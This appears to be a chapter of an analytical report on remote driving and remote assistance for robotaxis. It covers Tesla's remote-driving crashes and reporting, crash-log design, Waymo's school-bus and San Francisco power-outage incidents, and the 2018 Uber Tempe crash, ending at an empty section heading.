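Tesla's newer robotaxi, the Cybercab, strengthens the case for remote driving because a police officer cannot simply get in and drive it out of the way. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) records that Tesla put a small number of Cybercabs, which have no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals, into commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026. The five remote-driving crashes all involved Model Ys, which have a steering wheel. In the first two, a safety monitor was already on board, and Tesla could have considered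 having that person move the car instead.

The speed limit reduces the harm from a mistake more than the chance of one. A car at 10 mph has a ninth of the kinetic energy it has at 30 mph. But in July 2025 the car went over a kerb, and if someone had been standing between the kerb and the fence, even 8 mph could have caused a serious injury. Waymo has a narrower tool for stuck cars, limited to 2 mph at fixed steering angles. Electrek reported that Waymo told Markey it had used the tool only in training. With a delay of 0.3 s and a reaction time of 1 s, a car at 2 mph travels 1.2 m before it starts to brake, compared with 5.8 m at 10 mph. A 2 mph limit would have made the first two crashes much gentler, but it would not have prevented the other three, which all happened at 2 mph or less.

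### What so few crashes can show

Electrek reports that every remote intervention in a Tesla crash report ended in a collision, and Loynds (2026) repeats this in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*. This is true, but we can learn very little about remote driving from it, because companies file these reports only after a crash. They don't file one when a remote driver frees a car without hitting anything.

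The number of crashes per takeover would be a useful figure. Five crashes would mean one collision per 100 takeovers if Tesla's remote staff had taken over 500 times, but one per 10,000 if they had taken over 50,000 times. Even if Tesla published the number of takeovers, five crashes would be too few to estimate the rate precisely. With 500 takeovers, the true crash rate could plausibly be from 0.3% to 2.3%.

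According to Motorhead, Tesla's cars covered nearly 2 million miles without a safety monitor through September 2026 and had 24 crashes, or about one every 83,000 miles. Remote drivers were controlling the car in three of them. Without those three, the rate would be about one every 95,000 miles, so remote driving accounts for only a small part of the fleet's crashes.

Counting only the miles that remote drivers drove would give them a much higher crash rate, but comparing that rate with the ADS's would be unfair, because remote drivers take over only when the car is already in trouble and the ADS drives all the easy miles. If remote drivers drove one mile in every thousand, for example, or about 2,000 miles, three crashes would mean one every 670 miles.

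A fairer comparison is with crashes the ADS had in similar places. In January 2026 it reversed after finding an alley blocked and hit an electrical pole at 1 mph. The same month, on a narrow street, the mirror of a car it was driving struck a parked tow truck at 4 mph. These crashes closely resemble the two in August, so narrow gaps may be a problem for both the ADS and the remote drivers, though four crashes are too few to show which handles them better.

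The ADS also crashed at higher speeds than Tesla allows its remote staff to drive. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* describes a car that drove over a pothole in Dallas at about 29 mph in September 2026, after which a passenger reported seeking medical care. In Alvarez's list of the fleet's first 17 crashes, another road user caused eight, the ADS hit something in seven, and a remote driver hit something in two.

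Motorhead points out that Waymo and Zoox have filed more than 2,700 crash reports since 2021, none of which describes a remote operator driving. This is expected of companies whose remote staff give advice, and it doesn't show that advice is safer. Tesla's five crashes do show that handing a stuck car to a person is not in itself a safe fallback. They also point to the first few metres after a takeover as something Tesla and NHTSA could study.

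### How the crashes reached the public record

NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report certain crashes since June 2021. It covers vehicles with an ADS and vehicles with driver-assistance systems, which need a human driver's constant attention. Companies must report some crashes within one or five days of learning of them and others monthly. Each report has fields including the place, the speed before the crash, the object hit, any injuries, the automation in use and the type of driver or operator. It also has a narrative in which the company describes the crash in its own words.

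NHTSA's *SGO 2021 01 Data Element Definitions* includes a report type for updates, so a company can correct an earlier report. Tesla corrected its report on the fence crash to show that no airbag had deployed and the car had not been towed. NHTSA uses the latest version in its charts.

Until May 2026, Tesla marked every robotaxi crash narrative as confidential business information. According to Electrek, it was the only company with an ADS to do so. Tesla argued that competitors could use the narratives to judge its progress and that publication would harm it financially. Anyone looking up the July 2025 crash would have learned that a Tesla with its ADS engaged had hit a fixed object at 8 mph and that someone had a minor injury. They would naturally have concluded that the software had driven into the fence.

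The missing narratives also affected public comparisons with human drivers. In February, Fortune (2026) reported 14 robotaxi crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles, several times the rate for human drivers. A human was driving in at least one of the 14, the fence crash. When Tesla released all 17 narratives in May, they showed that other road users had caused many of the crashes. Tesla's secrecy had therefore hidden evidence in its favour as well as its remote drivers' mistakes. Tesla still withholds some information about its driver-assistance system. In October, *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) reported that the company had redacted its report on a crash that killed a man in another car.

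The Houston crash, which appeared in NHTSA's data in July 2026, was the first for which Tesla entered "Remote (Commercial / Test)" as the type of operator. This category covers a person outside the car, other than a consumer, who can drive it remotely. The entry alone does not prove that the person was driving at the moment of impact, so a reader still needs the crash narrative to determine that.

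Tesla used the same category for both August crashes, but not for the first two. In its earlier reports, it had either left the field blank or listed someone inside the car. Listing the safety monitor would have correctly shown that one was present, but it would have concealed who was driving. A researcher who searched NHTSA's data for remote operators in November 2026 would have found three of the five crashes, and would have had to read the narratives to find the other two.

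All five reports also list the ADS as "verified engaged", although each narrative describes a person driving. This may be correct under NHTSA's way of counting. Espeland (2026), in an analysis for the agency, includes any crash in which the ADS was engaged during the 30 seconds before impact. At 8 mph a car travels 107 m in that time, so a remote driver could take over, drive about 100 m and hit a fence, and it would still count as an ADS crash.

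Alternatively, part of the ADS may have kept running while the person drove, as in shared control. An investigator would then want to know why it did not brake before the fence. The public reports do not give the time of the takeover or describe what the software was doing, so it is unclear which explanation is right. The remote driver and whoever trained them may be accountable in either case, and the people who designed the software may be too if it was still running.

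Even a report with a full narrative is only the company's summary. In a June 2026 report on a crash that did not involve a remote driver, Tesla wrote that its car "came to a stop" before an SUV reversed into it. But Tesla entered "Backing" in the field for the car's movement, and only the car's data could show which was right.

NHTSA has also questioned how promptly Tesla reports crashes. Its *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) lists numerous reports that arrived several months or more after the crash. The agency asked Tesla to explain each delay, list any system outages, and say whether faulty communication modules in its cars had kept crash data from reaching the company. Tesla had until 21 November 2025 to answer. The letter does not find that Tesla broke the rules or single out remote driving. But a late report would be particularly harmful after a remote-driving crash if Tesla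 deletes its recordings of the operator's screen after a few weeks.

### What a log would have to hold

Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017) that every robot should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. The recorder would continuously store what the robot senses and the relevant parts of its internal state, so that investigators could find out how and why the robot caused an accident. A remotely driven car would need a second recorder at the operator's desk, because half of the control loop is there.

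Tesla does not explain in its narrative of the fence crash why the remote driver went over the kerb. Several explanations are possible, and each requires different evidence, which the two recorders would have to store.

| Possible explanation | Record that would test it |
|---|---|
| The driver could not see the kerb | The picture as the desk displayed it |
| The picture was out of date | Delay of each video frame and each command |
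| The car turned further than the driver commanded | Commands sent from the desk and commands the car carried out |
| The ADS was still steering | The time of each handover, and which functions stayed on |
| The driver was tired or poorly trained | Operator's identity, with shift and training records |
| The driver saw the kerb and misjudged it | No direct record; an interview may help |

The log should include the video that the remote operator saw, which may have been less clear than the car's own recording. It should also identify the operator, though the public report need not. Tesla could publish an anonymous number for each operator, which would show whether one person had several crashes, and investigators could obtain the name.

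Existing rules cover only parts of this list. US rules on event data recorders, the crash recorders in ordinary cars, require a record when the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h (5 mph) within 150 ms. A car that hits a tree stump at 2 mph cannot lose that much speed. A recorder that recorded only what the rules require would have kept nothing from the last three crashes.

UN Regulation No. 157, on cars that can keep their lane without the driver's help, requires a different recorder, which logs when the system switches on or off, when the driver overrides it and when it asks the driver to take over. Such a record would have shown whether the ADS was on when the car hit the fence, but not what a remote driver saw. German law comes closer to covering that, but it doesn't require a recording of the picture on the remote driver's screen either.

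### Two clocks that disagree

The recorders in the car and at the desk each have a clock, and a small difference between the clocks can make the evidence unreliable. Suppose a remote driver is driving a car at 8 mph, and a barricade comes into the camera's view at 10.00 s on the car's clock. The video takes 0.15 s to reach the desk, so the barricade appears on the screen at 10.15 s on the car's clock. According to the desk's log, the driver pressed the accelerator at 10.25 s.

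If the clocks agree, the driver pressed the pedal at 10.25 s, 0.10 s after the barricade appeared on the screen. If the desk's clock may be up to 200 ms fast or slow, the press could have come at any time from 10.05 s, which is 0.10 s before the barricade appeared, to 10.45 s, which is 0.30 s after, so an investigator cannot tell whether the barricade was on the screen when the driver pressed the pedal. If the clocks are within 20 ms of each other, the press came between 10.23 s and 10.27 s, when the barricade was visible.

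The desk's software could avoid most of this problem by labeling each command with the number of the video frame on the screen at that moment. If the barricade first appears in frame 300 and the command is labeled 303, the barricade was on the screen when the operator sent the command, even if the clocks are wrong. The frame number also helps the car measure the delay, because it can record on its own clock when it filmed frame 303 and when the command came back.

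Even a perfect record of this moment would not show whether the driver was careless, because nobody with a reaction time of 1 s could have responded to a barricade that had been visible for only 0.10 s or 0.30 s. The next two seconds matter more, because if the driver was still pressing the accelerator at 12 s, almost two seconds after the barricade appeared, that would be stronger evidence of carelessness.

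### The software's reasons and the driver's attention

If the ADS had driven into the fence, a good log would show what its cameras recorded, which objects it detected, what path it planned and what it commanded the wheels to do. Engineers could then replay the recording through the same version of the software to see whether it made the same mistake. They could also remove the fence from the recording, or make the kerb brighter, to find out what changes the result.

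This does not fully explain the mistake. A learned model calculates its path using a very large number of values adjusted during training, few of which an investigator could interpret. The log may store all of these values and still not show why the model chose the path that crossed the kerb. Repeated tests can show which inputs matter, which is often enough to correct the fault.

Software errors also tend to repeat. In September 2025 one of Tesla's cars turned into a car park in Austin and hit a metal chain across the entrance, and in May 2026 another did the same in Dallas. The repetition reflects badly on Tesla, but it makes the fault easier to predict and test for, since engineers can hang a chain across an entrance and check whether the next version stops.

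A log of a remote driver's commands can show that the driver turned left, but not whether they meant to enter a driveway, were avoiding something or confused two views on the screen. An eye tracker could show that they looked towards the kerb, but people can look at an object without noticing it. An investigator can ask the driver, who may misremember or give a misleading account to protect their job. The investigator should therefore take the statement promptly and compare it with the recording.

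Investigators can't repeat the crash with the same driver, as they could with software, because the driver now knows about the fence. They could instead have other trained operators drive in a simulator, using the recorded video and the same delay and controls. If most of them also drove over the kerb, the fault would probably lie in the video or the controls, and Tesla would bear more responsibility than the driver.

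## Waymo's remote assistants: a wrong answer and too many requests at once

Waymo's remote assistants answer questions and suggest paths while the automated driving system (ADS) steers, unlike a remote driver at Tesla, who can hit a fence by steering badly. The assistants can still cause problems by giving a wrong answer or by being too busy to answer.

### How a Waymo car gets an answer

Cones at a construction site may leave it unclear which lane is open. In an example from Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), the car's software sends a remote agent a question about which lane the cones close. The agent can watch live video from the car's exterior cameras, rewind it, and look at a three-dimensional drawing of what the software has detected. The software then combines the agent's answer with the car's sensor data. In harder cases, the agent can mark a lane as closed, request a particular lane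 or propose a path.

Other companies describe remote assistance in much the same way. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, told Senator Markey that Aurora's driverless trucks follow a suggestion only if they can do so safely. Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, replied to the same inquiry that agents wait in a pool rather than watch over particular cars, and that each request goes to a free agent with the right certification. The agent might check whether a car is clean or suggest a way round an obstacle. This usually takes seconds, and the agent then takes a request from another car. A specialised team in the United States handles crashes, police and towing.

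According to McNamara, the ADS resolves the vast majority of its requests by itself before an agent answers, and it can reject the answers it gets. In one of Waymo's videos, a car delays taking a suggested path because a cyclist is about to enter it.

### The school bus on East Oltorf Street

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus heading west in Austin, Texas, stopped in the right lane to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required approaching drivers to stop. An empty Waymo car was coming the other way. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot issue rules, describes the encounter in its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

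The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus in the second westbound lane. The ADS sent a question to a remote agent in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Before the agent replied, a fourth car passed the bus, this time in the lane beside the Waymo car. Up to this point, the Waymo car had obeyed the law better than those four drivers. The agent then answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out. The car behind it did the same. There was no crash.

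The agent gave a false answer, but how much they are to blame depends on what they saw, which the NTSB has not published. They would be less at fault if a car had crossed the camera's view or the picture had been badly exposed than if they had not been paying attention. Delay on the link is unlikely to explain the error, because Waymo reports a typical one-way latency of 150 ms from its US centres, and the bus had been standing there long enough for several cars to pass.

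The question itself was poorly designed because it covered both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. An agent who mistook the bus for a city bus would have answered "No", and so would one who thought its lights were off. With two separate questions, the software could have compared each answer with its own sensor data, and an investigator could now see which fact the agent got wrong.

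A wrong "No" could have killed a child, a far worse outcome than keeping an empty car waiting a little longer after a wrong "Yes". Waymo could have required a second agent to confirm any answer that sends a car past a possible school bus.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that in 1,000 encounters like this one the bus's signals are active in 700 and off in 300, and that agents answer correctly 98% of the time. They will wrongly answer "No" 14 times and rightly answer "No" 294 times, so 14 of 308 "No" answers, or about one in 22, will be wrong. If a second agent checks each "No" and makes mistakes independently of the first, about one in 1,000 of the "No" answers they agree on will be wrong. Two agents looking at the same bad picture might well make the same mistake, so the real improvement would be smaller.

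Waymo chose the question, trained the agent and let the car proceed on a single answer. It measures agents on speed as well as accuracy, which could encourage hasty answers. Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* notes that the Austin school district had asked Waymo to stop operating during school bus hours, and that Waymo refused.

Waymo told Markey that it immediately decertifies agents who make mistakes until they complete further training. If that were the only consequence, the agent would be a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a badly designed question. On the evidence so far, the wrong answer triggered the violation, but Waymo is accountable for most of what made it possible. The NTSB has not determined the cause, and its report was still preliminary in September 2026. Koopman expects a final report to take 12 to 24 months, so it would appear in 2027 or early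 2028.

### Whether the software rejects dangerous advice

All seven companies that Senator Edward J. Markey questioned assured him that their software would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox went furthest, writing that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk", even if the assistant had an outdated picture. Markey's office argues that the Austin event casts doubt on such assurances.

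The assurance is plausible when an agent suggests a path blocked by something the sensors can detect. For example, the ADS can compare the path with a cyclist's position and reject it. In Austin, the agent supplied a fact that the ADS had requested, presumably because its own data were inconclusive. If so, the ADS could not always detect a wrong answer.

The Austin event shows that an agent can cause a Waymo car to illegally pass a loading school bus, which is dangerous because a child may appear too late for any car to stop. It doesn't show that an agent can make the car drive into a person. The car's collision avoidance does not depend on the agent, so the car might still have braked if a child had run out from behind the bus.

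The agent may also have been doing more than assisting. Koopman argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that a person who tells a car the colour of a traffic light is performing part of the driving task. The same would apply to the signals on a bus. Bogdoll and colleagues also exclude classifying objects for the ADS from remote assistance. In Waymo's favour, a 2025 audit by the certification company TÜV SÜD found that its practices followed the industry's guidance on remote assistance. But how the agent's role is classified matters less here than the effect of the answer, which was to set a stationary car moving.

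Investigators had much better evidence here than the public has about Tesla's fence crash. The bus had cameras on its stop arms, and the NTSB could establish the question, the answer, their order and the agent's location. Waymo says it logs every interaction between an agent and a car, but the public record still doesn't include the image on the agent's screen.

### Software failures at other school buses

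Waymo cars had already been passing school buses for a different reason. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's account of the fault, traces it to a software release dated 20 August 2025. The release changed how the ADS predicted what other road users would do. Some cars slowed or stopped for a school bus, calculated that they were blocking it, and drove on to get out of its way. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions. It updated the software between 5 and 17 November 2025 and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December.

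That account doesn't mention any advice from remote agents. But eight weeks after Waymo had finished the update, the car on East Oltorf Street drove on once a remote agent had answered it. Better traffic-prediction software would not have corrected that answer.

The Robot Report describes a letter in which Austin's school district recorded 19 cases of Waymo vehicles illegally passing school buses. Five of these happened after Waymo had assured the district that its updates would solve the problem. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more cases. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA began to review in November 2026 whether the recall had worked. This review, called a recall query, covers 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after the update.

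NHTSA has opened a query but has not found that the recall failed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it has had no citations since March. NHTSA still has to determine what caused the later incidents, and some could involve wrong answers from agents. The NTSB is investigating another school bus passing in Austin on 25 March 2026, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026). Counting all these incidents together would hide the difference between a fault that engineers can reproduce and one person's mistake.

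### Markey's inquiry

Like the other six companies, Waymo would not tell Markey how often its remote staff intervene. It said the number was a trade secret and not very informative, because the ADS resolves most requests before anyone answers. That justifies leaving out unanswered requests, but Waymo could still publish how often its agents answer and how many of those answers change what a car does.

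The companies were more open about latency. The table shows what they told Markey. A dash means that the report gives no figure.

| Company | Typical one-way latency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms | – |
| Waymo, Philippines | 250 ms | – |
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 ms | 500 ms |
| Nuro | 200 ms | – |
| Motional | 300 ms from car to operator, 80 ms back | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 ms |
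| Aurora and Tesla | – | – |

Markey's office argues that the variation shows companies setting their own safety limits, and cites Neumeier's finding that a latency of 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous. But the office acknowledges that nobody has established what latency makes remote assistance dangerous. That threshold is probably higher than for remote driving, because the ADS brakes and steers without waiting for the agent.

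The link adds about 0.5 s to an exchange with an agent in the Philippines, compared with 0.3 s for an agent at a US centre. A cyclist riding at 5 m/s travels 1 m in the extra 0.2 s, but 25 m if the agent takes 5 s to look and answer. The agent's response time therefore makes the answer far more outdated than the longer link does, and the ADS has to check the road again wherever the agent is.

Markey's office also objects to Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines, who make up about half of its agents. No other company in the inquiry used overseas staff. Waymo requires its agents in the Philippines to hold a Philippine driving licence, not a US one, and Markey's office argues that a foreign licence does not show that a driver knows US road rules. Waymo replied that it trains these agents in local road rules, requires good English and a clean driving record, tests them for drugs and retrains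 them every six months. The agents who handle the most complex emergencies all work in the United States.

Knowing the rules matters when the question concerns a school bus, but the agent who gave the wrong answer in Austin was in Michigan, so working in the United States did not prevent the mistake. One event cannot show which group is more accurate. Waymo already measures whether agents answer correctly, so it could settle this by publishing error rates for each centre.

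The overseas centres raise a clearer problem for accountability. Contractors run them under Waymo's supervision, so a wrong answer may involve an agent, a contractor and Waymo across two countries. US investigators may find it harder to interview the agent or obtain the contractor's records. Britain's Law Commission had a similar worry about remote drivers abroad.

In a letter on 31 March, Markey (2026) asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance. He accepted that remote staff are not inherently unsafe and may be an important backup.

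### How many cars one person can serve

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or 43 cars per agent. This ratio counts only agents at work but all of Waymo's cars, including any that are charging or parked, so the number of cars on the road per agent is lower, though Waymo has not published it.

Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* presents the figures as proof that Waymo's cars are not remote-controlled and handle the vast majority of situations without help. It contrasts Waymo with China, where regulators long required about one remote operator for every three cars. The first conclusion is right, since nobody could drive 43 cars at once. The second is less certain, because each agent could answer many short requests. If each request took 30 s, 70 agents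 working around the clock could answer 1.4 million a week. Waymo's cars drive about 4 million miles a week, so that would be one answer every 2.8 miles. The actual number of requests is probably much lower, but it can't be inferred from the ratio of cars to agents.

Researchers in human-robot interaction, including Michael Goodrich and Dan Olsen, developed a simple formula for how many robots one person can serve, which they call fan-out:

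fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot can work before it needs attention, and interaction time is how long a person spends helping it. While the person helps one robot, the others use up their neglect time. The "+ 1" counts the robot that the person is helping.

If a request takes 30 s and a car can then drive for 21 minutes (1,260 s) before the next one, one agent can serve 1,260 ÷ 30 + 1 = 43 cars. The real values are secret, so this example only shows conditions under which Waymo's ratio of cars to agents would be sufficient.

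The formula assumes that requests arrive one after another. In practice they arrive irregularly, so a few cars will sometimes have to wait even if the agents have enough time on average. The larger danger is an event that shortens every car's neglect time at once, so that many cars need help together.

In a hypothetical example, each request takes an agent 30 seconds, so 70 agents can clear 8,400 requests an hour (70 × 120). After the traffic lights fail, 1,000 cars each send a request every five minutes, or 12,000 an hour in total. The queue then grows by 3,600 requests an hour, or 60 a minute.

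The queue does not grow forever, because a car waiting for an answer does not send another request. The agents complete 140 requests a minute. If each car spends five minutes of every cycle driving and being served, the agents can keep 700 cars out of the queue. The other 300 are waiting at any given time, each for a little over two minutes.

Now suppose the cars meet a dark signal every minute instead of every five. The agents can keep only 140 cars going, and the other 860 wait about six minutes each. Waymo would need 500 agents to prevent the queue. Changing the software so that cars no longer ask for help at every dark signal would be far more effective than hiring, provided the cars can cross safely on their own.

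This matters more as the fleet grows. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, put the fleet at 4,000 to 4,500 cars in October 2026. At 43 cars per agent, a fleet of 20,000 would need about 470 agents on duty. Waymo expects to need fewer, because its cars send fewer requests per mile as the software improves. But that rate is an average for ordinary days, and with a larger fleet, a city-wide failure would affect more cars at once.

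### The San Francisco power failure

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but it sometimes sent an agent a request to confirm that the car could proceed. Waymo reported in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that the surge in requests had created a backlog and delayed some answers.

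Waymo later explained in a filing with California's utilities regulator that this blocked streets because cars that requested confirmation waited until an agent dealt with the request. A total of 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

Waymo's data showed nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, according to *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). The company had 829 cars in the area, so the figure must count some cars more than once. Many accounts, including Walford's, mistakenly give a similar number of stalled cars.

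The county's transportation authority reports that stalled Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation, and that people had to move Waymo cars manually at least 63 times (SFCTA, 2026). Waymo counted 62 retrievals by its own roadside staff or tow trucks, and two cases in which emergency workers moved a car.

The surge also overwhelmed the people answering Waymo's emergency hotline. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called it 31 times. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) adds that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. A firefighter who finds an empty car across the road has nobody in it to talk to, so the car's owner can be accountable on the spot only if the firefighter can reach a person elsewhere.

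Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this was an "operational management failure" and did not appear to be a failure of the cars' software. The backlog fits that description, but management and software are hard to separate here, because engineers wrote the software to request confirmation and wait for it, while managers decided how many people would be available to answer. Each decision may have been reasonable for a small fleet. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution during its early deployment.

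In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith suggests another possible cause, a poor system for sorting and reassigning requests. Some Waymo cars were blocking others. If an agent helps the fifth car in a line before the first, the fifth car still cannot move. Requests therefore need to be ordered by where the cars are as well as when the requests arrived.

Smith also questions what counts as a safe fallback. SAE International's definition of a minimal risk condition allows a car to stop in a traffic lane, and Smith has long argued that the standard should set a minimum for how safe the stop must be. If a car pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not, Smith would arguably classify it as level 3, where a person must be ready to take over, instead of level 4.

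Waymo told Markey that its cars look for a safe place to pull over if they cannot maintain a stable connection. In San Francisco, many cars seem to have had a working connection but no agent free to respond. A fallback that starts only when the connection fails would not cover that situation. Aurora describes a broader rule, under which a request that goes unanswered for any reason must not affect safety, and the truck may have to pull off the road. Any company that relies on remote assistance should set a time limit after which a car stops waiting and clears the lane, if it can do so safely.

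### What Waymo changed

Waymo suspended the service during the power failure and told its cars to pull over, then brought them back to their depots in groups. Afterwards it changed the software so that staff can alert the whole fleet to a regional power failure, which allows the cars to cross dark junctions without contacting an agent. Waymo also said it had improved its staffing for major incidents, trained its hotline staff and introduced a system for deciding which problems to handle first.

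The software change removes the requests that caused the queue, so it should help more than a modest increase in staff. But it also means that no agent will be there to correct the ADS if it misjudges a dark junction, and every car with the same software may make the same mistake. Waymo's 7,000 successful crossings are encouraging, but they don't show how well the cars would do without confirmation, because agents approved some of those crossings.

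At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, Waymo's Sam Cooper said the company took full responsibility for the communication gaps. But Waymo would not disclose its ratio of agents to cars, how long stalled cars had blocked traffic or when it would have more staff. The city needed this information to judge whether Waymo's changes were adequate.

Supervisor Bilal Mahmood also questioned the reliance on agents in the Philippines, and Waymo's Chinmay Jain replied that their location had no effect on the failure. Jain is probably right, because an extra 0.1 s of delay in each direction cannot explain stops of two minutes or more.

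California had already passed a law in 2024 requiring driverless-car companies to connect emergency workers to a person within 30 seconds, starting in July 2026. The law makes the delay easy to measure, but a quick answer doesn't ensure that the company can move the car. Patrick Rabbitt of the San Francisco Fire Department told the hearing that remote staff were sometimes unable to do so.

### Help after a crash, and the crash record

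A remote agent was useful on 23 January 2026, when a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), another preliminary report, the girl ran into the road from between two stopped vehicles. The empty car was travelling at 17 mph. It braked, hit her and stopped almost immediately. She walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

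An agent in Novi called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until the police arrived. No agent could have prevented the collision, because the car had not requested help and there would have been no time to give it. But the car was empty, so someone else had to report the injury and deal with the police.

Waymo's main defence is its overall crash record. McNamara told Markey that over the first 127 million driverless miles, Waymo cars were in 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers in the same areas. A forum post, *Autonomous driving safety*, cites Waymo's figure of 82% fewer injuries over 220 million miles through March 2026. By August, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Have 16 Times Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026), Waymo was claiming 16 times fewer serious crashes, which is a reduction of about 94%.

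These percentages cover different periods and types of crash, so they don't measure a steady trend. They also come from Waymo's own comparison, but Waymo sends its crash reports to NHTSA without redacting the narratives, so outsiders can check the comparison more easily than one based on secret records. The distance is long enough to learn a good deal about injuries but much less about deaths. About 40,000 people a year die on US roads over roughly 3 trillion miles, so 220 million miles of average driving would lead to only about three deaths.

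Koopman disputes what the record implies. The recalled release changed how Waymo cars behaved near school buses, so miles driven with earlier software did not predict that problem. Based on a rough calculation, Koopman suggests that Waymo's rate of school bus violations might be ten times the human rate. The estimate is sensitive to how many illegal passings by human drivers go unrecorded. So many of the reports come from Austin partly because its buses have enforcement cameras.

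Both claims could be true, because a car might injure far fewer people overall and still break one important rule more often than human drivers do. A reader replied to Koopman that a car with rare weaknesses may be worth accepting if it prevents many more deaths and injuries. This is a good argument for keeping such cars on the road, but not for delaying repairs, since Waymo could have paused its service around school buses and kept the safety benefit elsewhere.

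The crash record also leaves out other harms, such as a delayed ambulance, unless they lead to a collision that Waymo has to report. And it measures the ADS and the remote agents together. As long as Waymo keeps the number of answered requests confidential, outsiders cannot tell how much of its good record depends on the agents.

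## The 2018 Uber test crash and how blame falls on the human

A Waymo agent waits for a car to send a request for help. Many other remote supervisors have to watch a machine that usually works and notice for themselves when it fails. Rafaela Vasquez had this task on 18 March 2018, when an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Vasquez sat in the driver's seat, where she could see the road directly and could steer and brake without a remote link that might delay her commands. These were better conditions than a remote supervisor would have had.

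### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo XC90 on which Uber had installed its own experimental ADS. At 9:58 p.m. it was driving itself at about 44 mph, just under the speed limit, while Herzberg pushed a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The times below come from the NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), which draws on the car's data and video of Vasquez.

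| Time before impact | Software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 s | – | Looks down |
| 5.6 s | Radar detects Herzberg; software labels her a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 s | Changes the label to unknown object and predicts that it will stay still | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 s | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 2.6 s | Changes the label to bicycle, then predicts that it will travel along the next lane | Looking down |
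| 1.5 s | Changes the label to unknown object, partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 s | Changes the label to bicycle, fully in the car's path; recognises an emergency and holds back the brakes | Looks up about 0.2 s later |
| 0.2 s | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gently | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 s | Switches off as Vasquez takes over | Starts to steer left |

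The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and Vasquez braked 0.7 s later.

The software detected Herzberg early enough but never predicted that she would cross. It predicted an object's path from the object's label and earlier positions, and discarded those positions whenever the label changed. Herzberg's label changed repeatedly, and each time the software treated her as a new object with no history of movement. Uber had also not programmed the software to expect pedestrians to cross outside a crosswalk, although it trained its operators to watch for pedestrians who did.

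### Why the car did not brake

If avoiding a collision required very hard or sudden braking, the software waited one second before acting. Uber feared that false alarms would make its cars brake violently, and relied on the operator to handle real emergencies, but the car gave no alert when the wait began. After the wait, the car braked hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gently, even though hard braking would have reduced the force of the impact.

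Removing the one-second wait would not have prevented the crash. Uber also limited how quickly braking could increase, to 5 m/s² per second. At that rate the brakes needed 1.4 s to reach the permitted maximum of 7 m/s², and only 1.2 s remained. By a rough calculation, the car would still have hit Herzberg at 30 to 35 mph, or at 20 to 25 mph with the limit of 20 m/s² per second that Uber adopted after the crash. Recognising her earlier would have helped far more. In Uber's simulation, software from September 2018 identified her 4.5 s before impact and braked in time to avoid her.

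The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking was off too. Its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's, and its brakes could not prioritise between commands from two systems. Volvo simulated the crash with this braking switched on and assumed ideal sensors. The simulated car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, found in a track test that the same model either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed down considerably.

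### What Vasquez and Uber did wrong

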